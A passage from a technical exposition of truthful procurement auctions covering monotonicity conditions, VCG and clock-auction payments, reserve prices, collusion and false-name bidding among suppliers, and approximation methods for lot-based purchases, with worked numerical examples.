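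Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 condition, cycle monotonicity, rules out such cases by checking longer chains of lies. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) presents it as a graph in which each possible report is a point. In procurement, the arrow from a true schedule to a false one shows how much the lie would add to the supplier's production cost. The payment may rise by at most that amount along the arrow, or the supplier would gain by lying. In the example, the first supplier would save 55 by reporting the middle schedule, the middle supplier would save 25 by reporting the last, and the last would incur an extra 75 by reporting the first. The arrows add up to −55 − 25 + 75 = −5. Changes in payment around a closed loop must add up to zero, so at least one must exceed its limit. Truthful payments exist exactly when no loop has a negative total, whatever costs are possible,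 as *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) notes.

The example depends on the supplier having only three possible schedules, as might happen if the buyer knew that the supplier used one of three machines. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that checking pairs is enough if each marginal cost can take any value from zero to some limit, whether or not the costs must also rise from unit to unit. More generally, checking pairs is enough when any weighted average of two possible schedules is also possible, a result that *Convex Choice* (2024) credits to Michael Saks and Lan Yu. Bikhchandani and colleagues' proof does not cover auctions that allocate units partly by lottery, and they give an example of such an auction that passes every pairwise check even though no payments would make truthful bids best.

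### A cost for every bundle of different items

When a supplier's items differ, it may need to state a cost for every combination. Ten identical units require at most ten numbers, but ten different items have 1,023 possible bundles. The extra detail lets a supplier show that two items share a set-up cost, or that delivering them together is cheaper. Gujar and Narahari consider a supplier whose machinery can make either items A and D or items B and C, but not both pairs. Such a supplier can overstate its cost for the less profitable pair to steer the buyer towards the other.

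Payments also become harder to calculate. With a single private cost, the integral in the payment formula runs upwards from the stated cost. With two private costs, either can be raised first, and the supplier's profit must be the same in either order. To ensure this, Gujar and Narahari assume that a small rise in the first bundle's cost changes the second bundle's chance of selling by the same amount as an equal rise in the second bundle's cost changes the first's.

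Ordinary methods of choosing what to buy often fail weak monotonicity. Minooei and Swamy give an example in which a buyer needs at least one item from each of three pairs: *u* or *x*, *x* or *y*, and *y* or *v*. One supplier owns both *u* and *v*. With the numbers multiplied by 100, *u* costs 100, *x* 150, *y* 105 and *v* 50. A standard method takes the pairs in order and raises a charge on each until the charges cover the full cost of one of its items, which the buyer then takes:

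- The charge on the first pair reaches 100 and covers *u*, leaving 50 of *x*'s cost uncovered.
- The charge on the second pair reaches 50 and covers *x*, leaving 55 of *y*'s cost uncovered.
- The charge on the third pair reaches 50 and covers *v*.

The supplier sells both its items. If it cuts its stated costs to 50 for *u* and 30 for *v*, the first charge stops at 50 and leaves 100 of *x* uncovered. The second charge must then rise to 100, which leaves only 5 of *y* uncovered, so the third charge covers *y* before *v*. The supplier has lowered both its stated costs but no longer sells *v*, because the lower cost of *u* changed how much of the other suppliers' items was left uncovered. When every supplier has only one item, many methods of this kind are monotone or need only simple changes to become so.

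Weak and cycle monotonicity can show that a finished allocation rule is faulty, but they give little help in designing a good one. If a supplier has 1,000 possible reports, the designer has to check 499,500 pairs of reports for each set of rival bids, and far more cycles. Neogi and colleagues note that the payments come from shortest paths through the graph of reports, and that few designers have managed to use either condition. A buyer with a fixed budget must also keep those payments within it.

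Truthfulness can also force the buyer to ask for more information. Nisan describes a result for auctions that always sell all *m* identical units to two bidders and guarantee more than half of the greatest possible value. If such an auction is truthful and the seller asks for values one quantity at a time, the seller may have to ask a bidder about all *m* quantities. Weak monotonicity gives every quantity a finite price, so any quantity the seller skips might be the one the bidder wants most. If the auction didn't have to be truthful, the seller could get as close to the greatest possible value as they liked with far fewer questions. Nobody has shown whether the same limit applies to auctions that may leave units unsold.

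Minooei and Swamy avoid much of the difficulty by setting a separate price for each item, using only the other suppliers' bids. The buyer takes every item whose stated cost is at or below its price, and pays that price. A supplier with several items has no reason to lie, because its bid on one item cannot affect the sale or the price of another. However, because the buyer decides on each item separately, it may take more than it needs. For problems like the one with three pairs, the guaranteed limit on the ratio of total cost to the minimum grows with the square of the number of items each supplier holds. Most other truthful auctions for suppliers with several private costs use either take-it-or-leave-it prices or VCG payments. VCG payments are truthful in every format described here if the buyer can find the allocation with the lowest total stated cost.

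## Buying a fixed quantity at least cost with Vickrey payments

VCG payments let a buyer fill a fixed order at the least total cost while keeping bids truthful. Vickrey devised them for identical units, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended them in the 1970s to a much wider range of decisions. When every supplier's marginal costs rise from unit to unit, the procedure has three steps:

1. Merge all the offers into one list and take the cheapest until the order is full.
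2. For each supplier that sells something, remove its offers and find the least cost of filling the order from the others.
3. Pay the supplier that cost, minus what the other suppliers' units cost in the division from step 1.

In the order for five units, the buyer takes two units from A, two from B and one from C.

| Supplier | Cost of the order without it | Others' cost in the chosen division | Payment | Production cost | Profit |
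|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 46 | 46 | 24 | 22 |
| B | 86 | 42 | 44 | 28 | 16 |
| C | 72 | 52 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | | | 110 | 70 | 40 |

*Clinching Auction*, a set of lecture notes from Brown University, gives a quicker way to find each supplier's payment by adding up the rival offers that the supplier displaces. A displaces B's third unit at 22 and C's second at 24. B displaces A's third unit at 20 and C's second at 24. C displaces only A's third unit at 20.

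The proof of truthfulness is short. Let *D* be the least cost of filling the order without A, which depends only on the other suppliers' bids. A's profit is

*D* − (the others' stated cost in the chosen division) − (A's true cost in that division).

A cannot change *D*, so it wants the division that gives the two amounts in brackets the lowest sum. The buyer picks the division with the lowest total stated cost. If A bids truthfully, this is the division A wants, and a false bid cannot lead to a better one for A. A also never makes a loss by bidding truthfully, because the buyer could leave A out at a cost of *D*, so the cheapest division costs at most *D*.

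Asking 30 for its third unit raised A's profit by 4 under a uniform price, but with Vickrey payments A still receives 46. If A asks 17 for that unit, it sells three units and receives 64, but they cost 44 to produce, so its profit falls from 22 to 20.

*Exploring the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* (Sessa, Walton and Kamgarpour, 2016) shows that the proof still works when the buyer restricts the possible divisions in almost any way. For example, a buyer may limit its purchases from first-time suppliers, or require its chosen suppliers to have twice the capacity it needs. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom) proves that, under weak assumptions about which costs are possible, no other payments are truthful if the division is always efficient and losers receive nothing. If suppliers' costs are independent of one another, requiring only Bayesian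 truthfulness does not reduce the expected payment.

### The descending clock

*An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) presents an open auction that leads to the same result. It sells goods at a rising price, but *Auctioning Many Divisible Goods* (Ausubel and Cramton, 2004) notes that analogous results hold for purchases, where the price typically falls. The buyer announces a high price and gradually lowers it. Each supplier states how many units it would sell at the current price, and may reduce that number but not increase it. Whenever a supplier's rivals together offer fewer units than the order requires, the supplier secures the difference at the current price. The auction ends when the total on offer equals the order.

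In the example, suppose each supplier withdraws a unit when the price falls to that unit's cost:

| Price | A offers | B offers | C offers | Units secured at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 26 | 3 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 1 | One by A, one by B |
| 22 | 3 | 2 | 1 | One by A |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 | One by B, one by C |

At a price of 24, B and C together offer only four units, so A is certain to sell at least one. At 22 they offer three, and A secures another. A receives 24 + 22 = 46, as in the sealed auction. Withdrawing a unit early does not change the price A receives for the units it still sells, because only its rivals' offers determine when A secures them.

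The clock reveals less about the winners' costs than sealed bids do. The auction stops at 20, so nobody learns that A's first two units cost 10 and 14. In a sealed auction, the buyer would learn that it had paid 46 for units costing 24, and could use this against A in later negotiations. A dishonest buyer could also open A's bid and invent a rival offer just above A's cost. Ausubel adds that a large gap between the winner's bid and the price can embarrass a government.

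Bidders also find the clock auction easier. Ausubel reports that when Kagel and Levin tested it, bidders achieved more than 99 per cent of the predicted gains from trade. A later experiment found that bids were closer to bidders' true values in the clock auction than in the sealed auction. Alejandro Manelli and colleagues found the sealed auction more efficient, because many subjects in the clock auction bid for units they had no use for. Their experiment also differed in making each bidder's values depend partly on what the others knew.

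Truthful bidding is a supplier's best strategy whatever the others do only if suppliers cannot see one another's quantities. If they can, a rival might keep all its units on offer until A cuts its own offer to two, and then leave, so A could gain by cutting early. The buyer can prevent this by telling suppliers only whether the auction is still open. When suppliers see quantities, truthful bidding is still an equilibrium if the buyer handles ties properly. Several withdrawals at one price can leave the buyer short, and it must then accept some of the withdrawn units. Okamoto (2018), in a comment also titled *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, gave a counterexample to Ausubel's original equilibrium result and changed the rules to restore it. Ausubel (2018), replying under the same title, agreed that he had misspecified the rule for ties and discussed processing bids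 one after another as a way to restore truthful bidding.

The clock fails more seriously when marginal costs fall. Suppose a buyer needs four units. Supplier X's first unit costs 30 and each further one costs 6, so four cost 12 each on average, and X offers all four at any price above 12. Supplier Y's units cost 2, 3, 5 and 22. When the price reaches 22, Y withdraws its fourth unit and X secures a sale of one. X cannot sell any more without a loss, because Y keeps its other three on offer until the price is below 6. X therefore makes one unit for 30 and is paid 22. The order costs 40 to produce, although Y could have filled it for 32. *An Efficient Ascending Auction for Private Valuations* (Baranov, 2018) reports that the known open versions of VCG for general costs and values require a different price list for each bidder, in which the price of a bundle need not equal the sum of its items'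 prices. Baranov avoids such lists by letting the auctioneer ask bidders for information beyond their demands at stated prices.

Both the clock and the sealed auction rely on each supplier knowing its own costs. If those costs depend on something all the suppliers must estimate, such as next year's fuel price, a supplier that wins many units has probably estimated too low. In Ausubel's model, with constant marginal values, the sealed auction is inefficient unless all capacities are equal and the total quantity is a whole multiple of that capacity. A clock that returns to its starting price whenever a bidder leaves can be efficient, but a bidder can enter under extra names and withdraw them to restart the price.

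### Pivotal suppliers and reserve prices

If A and C merge, the merged supplier has eight units and B has four. The buyer then cannot fill an order for five without the merged supplier, and the payment rule sets no limit on what that supplier receives. A buyer can detect this problem before the auction by subtracting the largest supplier's capacity from the total and checking whether the remainder is smaller than the order.

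The usual remedy is a reserve price, a maximum price per unit that the buyer announces in advance. In the calculation, it works like an outside source that offers any number of units at that price. With a reserve of 40, filling the order without the merged supplier would require all four of B's units for 81 and one outside unit for 40, a total of 121. B's two units cost 28 in the chosen division, so the merged supplier receives 93. Before the merger, A and C together received 66 for the same three units. Raising the reserve by 1 raises the payment by 1. In the clock auction, the reserve is the starting price, and the merged supplier secures its first unit at 40 as soon as the auction opens.

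Truthful bids remain best as long as the buyer sets the reserve without looking at the bids. A low reserve saves money but may leave the buyer short of units. With a reserve of 15, the buyer would get only three of the five units. Finding another supplier, or buying part of the order later, reduces the payment without that risk.

### Payments above the buyer's value

VCG payments can exceed what the order is worth to the buyer even if no supplier is pivotal. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2004), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, state when this happens. Let *V* be the value of the full order, *C* its least cost, and *C*<sub>−*i*</sub> its least cost without supplier *i*. If no supplier is pivotal, the buyer avoids a loss exactly when

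*V* − *C* ≥ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*C*<sub>−*i*</sub> − *C*).

The left side is the total gain from the purchase, and the right side is the suppliers' combined profit. In the example, the units cost 70 to produce and the profits add up to 40, so the order must be worth at least 110 for the buyer to avoid a loss. If it is worth 105, the buyer loses 5, even though the order is worth more than it costs to produce.

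If the order is worth only 80, A and B are both pivotal, because filling it would cost 92 without A and 86 without B, both more than the order is worth. Kothari and colleagues' rule pays a pivotal supplier its stated cost plus the buyer's whole gain, which is 10 here. A receives 34, B 38 and C 20, so the total is 92, which exceeds the order's value even though the rule caps each supplier's payment.

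Letting the buyer cancel a loss-making purchase gives suppliers a reason to lie. Suppose the order is worth 105 and everyone knows the buyer will cancel rather than pay 110. If C bids truthfully, the buyer cancels and C earns nothing. If C instead states a cost of 19 rather than 24 for its second unit, which it does not sell, A's payment falls to 41 and B's to 39. The total falls to 100, the purchase goes ahead, and C makes its profit of 2. Kothari and colleagues give a similar example in which a supplier understates a cost to prevent cancellation.

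A reserve price per unit is safer. If each unit is worth 21 to the buyer, it can set a reserve of 21 and never pay more than that for any unit. A then receives 42, B 41 and C 20, for a total of 103. But some offers may exceed the reserve and leave the order partly unfilled, so a reserve does not suit a buyer who has no use for a partial order. Kothari and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that no mechanism with voluntary participation, VCG or otherwise, can always make the efficient purchase without sometimes running a deficit.

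### How far payments exceed cost

Researchers on frugality study how far truthful payments exceed cost. In the example, the buyer pays 1.57 times the cost of production, but this ratio has no fixed limit. If each of the five winning units cost only 1 to make, the payments would still total 110, or 22 times the cost, because they depend on rivals' rejected offers. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether the buyer could have found a better deal.

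The cost of replacing each supplier is a more useful measure. Suppose *I* identical suppliers sell *q* units each, and each supplier's marginal cost rises by *ρ* with every additional unit. If one supplier left, each of the others would have to make *q*/(*I* − 1) more units, and their marginal cost would rise by *ρq*/(*I* − 1). On average, the VCG payment per unit exceeds the marginal cost of the last unit sold by half this increase. With three suppliers, the excess is *ρq*/4, while supply reduction under a uniform price would raise the price by *ρq*. With ten suppliers, the figures are *ρq*/18 and *ρq*/8. The buyer in the five-unit example would pay less under a uniform price only if the suppliers bid truthfully.

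Sessa and colleagues calculated VCG payments from the bids in a 2014 Swiss auction for power reserves, which are standby capacity for balancing the electricity grid. Winning suppliers receive what they bid, which came to 2.29 million Swiss francs. VCG payments on the same bids would have been 2.53 million, about 10 per cent more. The researchers then reduced every bid by a tenth, as a guess at true costs, which lowered the pay-as-bid total to 2.06 million and the VCG total to 2.28 million. But when they also fixed the quantity of each type of reserve, VCG payments rose to 7.97 million, with the same winners.

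The difference arises because the grid operator could also buy reserves in later daily auctions, so it could replace any winner of the weekly auction fairly cheaply. Once the quantities were fixed, it had to replace each winner from the remaining weekly bids. A buyer who can postpone part of an order may therefore save far more than it would by changing the payment rule. The exact amounts are less reliable, since nobody knows the suppliers' true costs.

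VCG payments also give different prices for identical units. A receives 23 per unit on average, B 22 and C 20. Replacing the units of a supplier that sells more requires more expensive offers from its rivals, so large suppliers tend to receive more per unit. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example of a sale in which two bidders each win one unit with a bid of 12, but one pays 8 and the other pays 1. Losing bidders and the public may consider this unfair. The buyer can explain in advance that each payment is the sum of the rival offers the supplier displaced, or use the clock, in which everyone can see the price at which a unit sells. If every unit must have the same price, the buyer has to accept some supply reduction.

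### Mergers, false names and collusion

Truthful bidding is best for a supplier acting alone, but suppliers may merge, agree on their bids, or enter under several names. Which of these is profitable depends largely on whether marginal costs rise or fall with quantity.

| | All suppliers' marginal costs rise | Some suppliers' marginal costs fall |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Never reduces joint profit | Can reduce joint profit |
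| Bidding under several names | Never pays | Can pay |
| Losing suppliers cutting their bids together | Never pays | Can pay |
| Winning suppliers raising their rejected offers together | Can pay | Can pay |

Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2017) prove in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* that if every supplier's marginal cost rises with quantity, the separate profits of any group of winners add up to no more than the extra cost of filling the order without that group. The group would earn that same amount as a single supplier, so merging cannot reduce its profit.

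A merger can raise payments even if the buyer could fill the order without the merged firm. Suppose the buyer wants only four units. It buys two from A and two from B, and pays A 40. C sells nothing, but its first unit, offered at 18, limits A's payment. If A and C merge, the buyer pays the merged supplier 53 for the same two units, because B's third and fourth units are now the only replacements. The buyer should look for common ownership before the auction and set a reserve price that allows for it.

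The same result means that a supplier does not gain by bidding under several names. Suppose A enters the five-unit auction under two names, with costs of 10 and 20 under the first and 14 and 30 under the second. The first name receives 22 and the second 20, for a total of 42 instead of the 46 A would receive under one name. The total is lower because the first name's rejected offer at 20 now limits the second's payment.

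A supplier can profit greatly from bidding under false names when a rival's costs fall or the rival sells only in large blocks. Sessa and colleagues consider a purchase of 800 megawatts (MW) in which one power plant asks 40,000 francs for the full amount and another asks 50,000. The first wins and receives 50,000. If a third plant, whose true cost is 45,000, enters under four names and offers 200 MW for nothing under each, all four names win. Without any one of them, the buyer would have to take the first plant's whole block for 40,000, so each name receives 40,000 and the buyer pays 160,000 in total.

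Sessa and colleagues repeat the example with smaller quantities on offer:

| First plant's price for 200, 400, 600 and 800 MW | Payment to each name | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 800 MW only, at 40,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 12,000; 25,000; 33,000; 40,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| 8,000; 19,000; 30,000; 40,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |

In the middle row, the first plant's later steps are cheaper than its early ones, and the third plant still makes a profit of 3,000. In the last row, the steps are much more even, and the third plant would lose 13,000. Asking for prices on smaller quantities therefore helps if suppliers have not quoted them, but it cannot remove the problem if their marginal costs really do fall. The buyer can verify identities, and should be suspicious of several unfamiliar bidders offering similar amounts at implausibly low prices. Identity checks do not protect the buyer completely, because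 four independent newcomers with no costs would also raise the payment to 160,000. If all suppliers' marginal costs rise with quantity, an additional supplier never raises the total payment.

Rising costs are not enough to prevent profitable collusion when the order includes different products. Karaca and colleagues describe a buyer who needs two kinds of power reserve and can use a third kind in place of both. One supplier offers the third kind for $500, while the cheapest offers for the other two are $350 and $250. The supplier of the third kind should win. But if the two losers both cut their bids to zero, they win and receive $400 each, for a joint profit of $200.

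Winning suppliers can cooperate to raise their payments even when the units are identical and each further unit costs more to supply. In the five-unit order, suppose A and B both ask 40 for their third and fourth units. The division stays the same, but A's payment rises to 50, B's to 50 and C's to 40, so the buyer pays 140 instead of 110. A's false offers raise B's and C's payments but not its own, which rises because of B's false offers. Ausubel notes that this cooperation can be an equilibrium under Vickrey payments, because neither supplier gains by abandoning it. But each risks missing a profitable sale if a rival's offer turns out higher than expected, and in Ausubel's clock auction this risk rules out everything except truthful bidding when every pattern of values is possible. A sudden rise in the winners' rejected offers, with no change in their accepted ones, is a warning sign. A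 reserve price limits the buyer's loss, but as Karaca and colleagues point out, no auction can prevent all the suppliers from raising their bids together.

If falling costs are unavoidable, the buyer can give up some of the incentive for truthful bidding to make manipulation by groups unprofitable. In another example from Karaca and colleagues, one supplier offers 400 MW for $100, another offers 400 MW for $400, and a third sells only the full 800 MW, for $600. The first two win and receive VCG payments of $200 and $500, which is $100 more in total than the third supplier's bid. Merging would cut their joint payment to $600, so they would gain from it only if it saved them more than $100 in costs. VCG payments can therefore prevent mergers that would make production cheaper.

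A core-selecting payment rule keeps payments low enough that no other group of suppliers could make a deal with the buyer that left all of them, including the buyer, better off. Karaca and colleagues recommend the payments closest to VCG that meet this condition, which are $150 and $450 here. Losing suppliers then cannot gain by lowering their bids together, and no supplier can earn more by bidding under several names than it would by bidding truthfully under VCG. But the first supplier can gain up to $50 by overstating its cost. Governments have used similar rules to sell spectrum licences in Britain and Switzerland.

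## Volume discounts and lots: when the cheapest division is hard to compute

Taking the cheapest units one at a time finds the least-cost division only if every supplier's marginal costs rise. Many suppliers instead offer a lower unit price on larger orders, refuse orders below a minimum, or sell only a fixed lot. Suppose a buyer wants 100 units and receives three all-or-nothing offers:

| Supplier | Units in the lot | Cost per unit | Cost of the lot |
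|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 9 | 540 |
| Y | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Z | 50 | 10 | 500 |

If the buyer accepts lots in order of unit price, lowest first, it takes X's and then, still 40 units short, Y's. It gets 110 units for 1,040, although Y and Z could have supplied exactly 100 for 1,000. By comparing only unit prices, the buyer overlooks the ten wasted units, and this mistake can be far more expensive. If the offers were 99 units at 1 each, a lot of 1,000 units at 2 each and a single unit at 3, the buyer would take the first two for 2,099, although the first and last together cost only 102.

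### A knapsack problem

Choosing the cheapest set of lots that reaches a given size is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag. The problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every large case quickly unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP). Twenty lots can be combined in about a million ways, and 100 lots in more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

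Kothari and colleagues note that a simple method finds the cheapest division when suppliers offer volume discounts but have no capacity limits. Each supplier's unit price is lowest for the whole order, so the buyer gives everything to the supplier with the lowest price for all 100 units. When no supplier can make all 100, the buyer has to split the order, and every split gives up some discounts to gain others.

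A buyer with a small order can still find the exact answer by drawing up a table. For each quantity from 1 to 100, the table shows the lowest cost of getting at least that many units from X alone, then from X and Y, then from all three. It has 300 entries, and VCG payments work as before: Y and Z win, and each receives 1,040 − 500 = 540, for a total of 1,080. But the table grows with the order, reaching two billion entries for ten million units and 200 suppliers, and the buyer must also find the least cost without each winner. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, therefore look for methods whose running time grows with the number of digits in the quantity rather than with the quantity itself. Such methods can usually find only a division that is close to the best.

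### Why approximation breaks VCG payments

Suppose the buyer keeps the VCG formula but chooses lots by unit price, both when it divides the order and when it works out the cost of filling the order without each supplier. Without X, it would take Y and Z for 1,000. Y's lot in the chosen division costs 500, so X receives 1,000 − 500 = 500 for a lot that costs X 540 to supply. If X states a cost of 610 instead, its unit price rises above 10, the buyer takes Y and Z, and X avoids the loss of 40.

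The proof that VCG payments are truthful relies on the buyer finding the division with the lowest total stated cost, because that is also the division a truthful supplier wants. Here the buyer picks a division that costs 1,040, and X can lie to make the buyer pick one that costs 1,000. Software that stops searching once it is within one per cent of the optimum can also give suppliers an incentive to lie, though a smaller one.

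### Monotone rules with threshold payments

X has one private number, the cost of its lot, so the buyer can make any monotone rule truthful with threshold payments. The unit-price rule is monotone because a supplier that lowers its stated cost moves up the list. X would still win with any stated cost up to 600, so it receives 600. Y, which comes before Z in a tie, would win with any stated cost up to 500, so it receives 500. The buyer pays 1,100, compared with 1,080 under exact VCG payments. The suppliers' total cost is still 40 higher than under the cheapest division.

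To get closer to the least cost, the buyer can round the costs so that a small table covers them all, and then solve the rounded problem exactly. The size of the rounding step matters. If it depends on the bids, the rule may stop being monotone. Suppose the buyer needs 100 units and rounds each cost up to a whole number of steps, with the step equal to a tenth of the highest bid. Supplier E makes the highest bid and considers cutting it from 100 to 99:

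| Supplier | Units in the lot | Stated cost | Steps if E bids 100 | Steps if E bids 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80 | 100 or 99 | 10 | 10 |
| F | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 50 | 59 | 6 | 6 |
| J | 50 | 66 | 7 | 7 |

If E bids 100, the buyer takes E, F and G at 12 steps instead of H and J at 13. If E bids 99, the step shrinks from 10 to 9.9, and F and G rise to two steps each. E, F and G then total 14 steps, so the buyer takes H and J, and E loses the sale because it lowered its bid.

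*Approximation techniques for utilitarian mechanism design* (Briest, Krysta and Vöcking) solved this problem for bidders with a single lot. *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and Ron, 2023) describes the method as, in effect, trying every possible step size and keeping the best result, so that no bidder can change the steps. Minooei and Swamy note that it works for buying as well as selling.

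*A Truthful FPTAS Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response in Colocation Data Centers* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to buying power reductions. In an emergency, the operator of a shared data centre must cut its electricity use by a set amount. Each tenant offers one reduction at a stated cost, and the operator can cover any shortfall from backup storage at a known price. For each power of two 2<sup>*k*</sup>, the algorithm considers only offers that cost at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>, rounds their costs down to multiples of *ε*2<sup>*k*</sup>/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of tenants, and solves the rounded problem exactly. It then keeps the cheapest result.

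Picking the best result from several monotone rules is not always monotone. Suppose a supplier wins under one rule and loses under another. If lowering its bid made the second result cheaper, the buyer might switch to that result, and the supplier would then lose. Exact solutions on a fixed grid avoid this problem because a losing bid has no effect on the cost of the solution. Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanism is truthful about both the cost and the size of each offer, and that its total cost can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum. The running time grows with *n*<sup>3</sup>/*ε* and with the number of digits in the largest cost.

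Most suppliers that can sell several quantities need more than one number to describe their costs. One number is enough if the buyer can rank all the possible cost schedules so that a supplier with a better rank has a lower extra cost for any increase in quantity. This condition, which economists call the single-crossing property, holds, for instance, if all the suppliers use the same technology and differ only in one private measure of efficiency. It makes monotonicity sufficient for truthfulness. Babaioff and colleagues use it to design a deterministic truthful auction for selling identical units that comes within any chosen percentage of the greatest possible value. Their rounding step depends on the highest bid, but they give the highest bidder a bonus that grows with its bid, so that a winner does not lose when the step changes.

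### Exact choice from a restricted list

A buyer can keep VCG payments if it restricts the divisions it will consider. Before seeing any bids, it makes a list short enough to search completely, then always chooses the cheapest division on it. The proof of truthfulness still holds, because no division on the list suits a truthful supplier better than the one the buyer chooses. Such rules are called maximal-in-range. Dobzinski and Nisan cite a theorem by Nisan and Amir Ronen that VCG payments are truthful only with a maximal-in-range rule, or with one that always achieves the same total value as such a rule.

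For a seller, such a list can be short and still guarantee a good result. Dobzinski and Nisan consider a seller with *m* units and *n* bidders whose values for different quantities follow any pattern. The seller divides the units into *n*<sup>2</sup> equal bundles, plus any remainder, and finds the best way to allocate whole bundles. With ten bidders and a million units, there are 100 bundles of 10,000 units each.

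This always secures at least half of the maximum value. In the best unrestricted allocation, the bidder with the most units has at least 100,000. If that bidder accounts for at least half the total value, the seller can give it everything. Otherwise, the seller can give it nothing and use its units to round the other nine bidders up to whole bundles, which takes fewer than 90,000 units. The others then keep all their value, which is more than half the total. Both allocations are on the list, so the best one on the list is at least as good as either.

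The guarantee improves if each bidder states a value for only a few quantities. The seller can then give *t* of the bidders exactly the quantities they asked for and give the rest equal bundles. This secures at least 1 − 1/(*t* + 1) of the greatest value, or 90 per cent if *t* is nine. But the number of cases grows very quickly with *t*. With 20 bidders who each name three quantities, there are about 3.3 billion ways to choose nine bidders and their quantities. Dobzinski and Nisan prove that no auction with VCG payments can avoid this kind of growth unless P = NP. They also prove that if values can follow any pattern, an auction with VCG payments that guarantees more than half of the greatest value needs communication that grows in proportion to *m*.

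### Why the guarantees for selling do not carry over

Restricting the list can greatly increase what a buyer spends. If the buyer in the first example leaves the pair Y and Z off its list, and Y and Z each cost 1 while X costs 1,000, the buyer spends 1,001 when the best division costs 2. Minooei and Swamy note that the ratio of the buyer's spending to the lowest possible cost has no limit if the list omits any division in which every supplier is needed. The buyer has to replace the units of a supplier it leaves out, and the replacements can cost any amount, whereas a seller who leaves out one bidder loses only what that bidder would have paid or gained.

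A short list of divisions can also make a supplier pivotal. If the buyer considers only X with Y and Y with Z, it cannot fill the order without Y. An outside source with a known price of 12 per unit would solve that problem and limit the total cost to 1,200. It would not limit the ratio of the total cost to the cost of the best division, because the best division could still cost almost nothing.

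An exact result for selling carries over to buying, because minimising the cost of what suppliers sell is the same as maximising the cost of what they keep, but an approximation may not. Suppose the lots on offer would cost 10,000 in total and the cheapest way to fill the order costs 1,000, so the suppliers avoid costs of 9,000. A rule that guarantees 99 per cent of those savings, or 8,910, may spend 1,090 on the order. A 1 per cent error in selling thus becomes a 9 per cent error in buying, and the buyer's error grows as the order becomes smaller relative to the total on offer.

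If the buyer is flexible about the quantity, it can lengthen the list instead. *Mechanisms for Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions with a Few Distinct Goods* (Krysta, Telelis and Ventre, 2015) presents a truthful auction for a seller of a few different goods. The auction achieves the full optimal value if the seller may oversell each good by a small percentage. A buyer can adapt the idea by accepting a slightly short delivery. For example, a buyer might want a million units from 50 suppliers and tolerate a shortage of 1 per cent. It rounds each supplier's quantity up to a multiple of 200 and accepts any division whose rounded quantities reach a million. Rounding adds fewer than 200 units per supplier, so the real shortage is less than 10,000.

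Every division that fills the order is still on the list, so the cheapest division on it costs no more to produce than the original minimum. The table needs 5,000 columns instead of a million. Truthful bids are still best under VCG payments because the buyer finds the exact minimum over a list that does not depend on stated costs. The method works only if suppliers cannot gain by misstating the size of their lots, and if the buyer can do without the missing units or buy them later.

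### Lotteries

An auction can also choose its division partly at random. A universally truthful auction picks at random among truthful auctions, so a supplier does best to bid truthfully even if it knows in advance which one will be picked. In an auction that is truthful in expectation, bidding truthfully is best only on average over the random outcomes.

For example, suppose supplier X has an 80 per cent chance of selling if it states a cost of up to 500, and a 50 per cent chance if it states a higher cost of up to 600. When it sells, the buyer pays it 562.50 after the lower bid and 600 after the higher one. X's true cost is 540. Bidding truthfully is better on average, because X earns 60 half the time, for an average of 30, whereas if it states 500 it earns 22.50 in 80 per cent of cases, for an average of 18. But suppose the buyer decides by drawing a number from 1 to 100, and X sells if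 the number is at most 80 after the lower bid or at most 50 after the higher one. If X knew that the number would be 65, it would state 500 and earn 22.50, because a truthful bid would not sell. A supplier that dislikes risk may also prefer the lower bid, which makes a sale more likely.

Randomization improves the guarantees for auctions that sell goods. Babaioff and colleagues report that truthful-in-expectation auctions for identical units can come within any chosen percentage of the greatest possible value, whatever pattern the bidders' values follow. Vöcking achieved the same accuracy with a universally truthful auction, but its running time grows faster as the chosen percentage shrinks.

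The results for buying are weaker. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier auction for power reductions that is truthful in expectation and costs at most twice the minimum. Minooei and Swamy get the same factor of two for a buyer who must choose which depots to open to serve its customers. Each supplier owns several possible sites and privately knows the cost of opening each one. Their method converts certain ordinary approximation algorithms into lotteries. Shaddin Dughmi and Tim Roughgarden's general method comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum on many selling problems, but Minooei and Swamy report that for buying it limits the error only as an amount of money, not as a percentage.

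### Accepting a small gain from lying

Kothari and colleagues use VCG payments with a division that is only approximately the cheapest, and limit how much a supplier can gain by lying. Suppliers in their auction bid discount schedules. For example, a supplier that can make at most 25 units might ask 10 each for 5 to 9 units, 8 each for 10 to 19, and 7 each for 20 to 25. Each price applies to every unit bought from that supplier, so nine units cost 90 but ten cost 80. The schedule's breakpoints are the quantities at which each price begins and the supplier's capacity.

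The algorithm relies on there always being a cheapest division in which at most one supplier sells a quantity that is not one of its breakpoints. If two suppliers sold such quantities, the buyer could move units from the more expensive one to the cheaper one until either reached a breakpoint, without raising the total cost. The buyer can therefore treat all but one of the suppliers as offering a few fixed lots.

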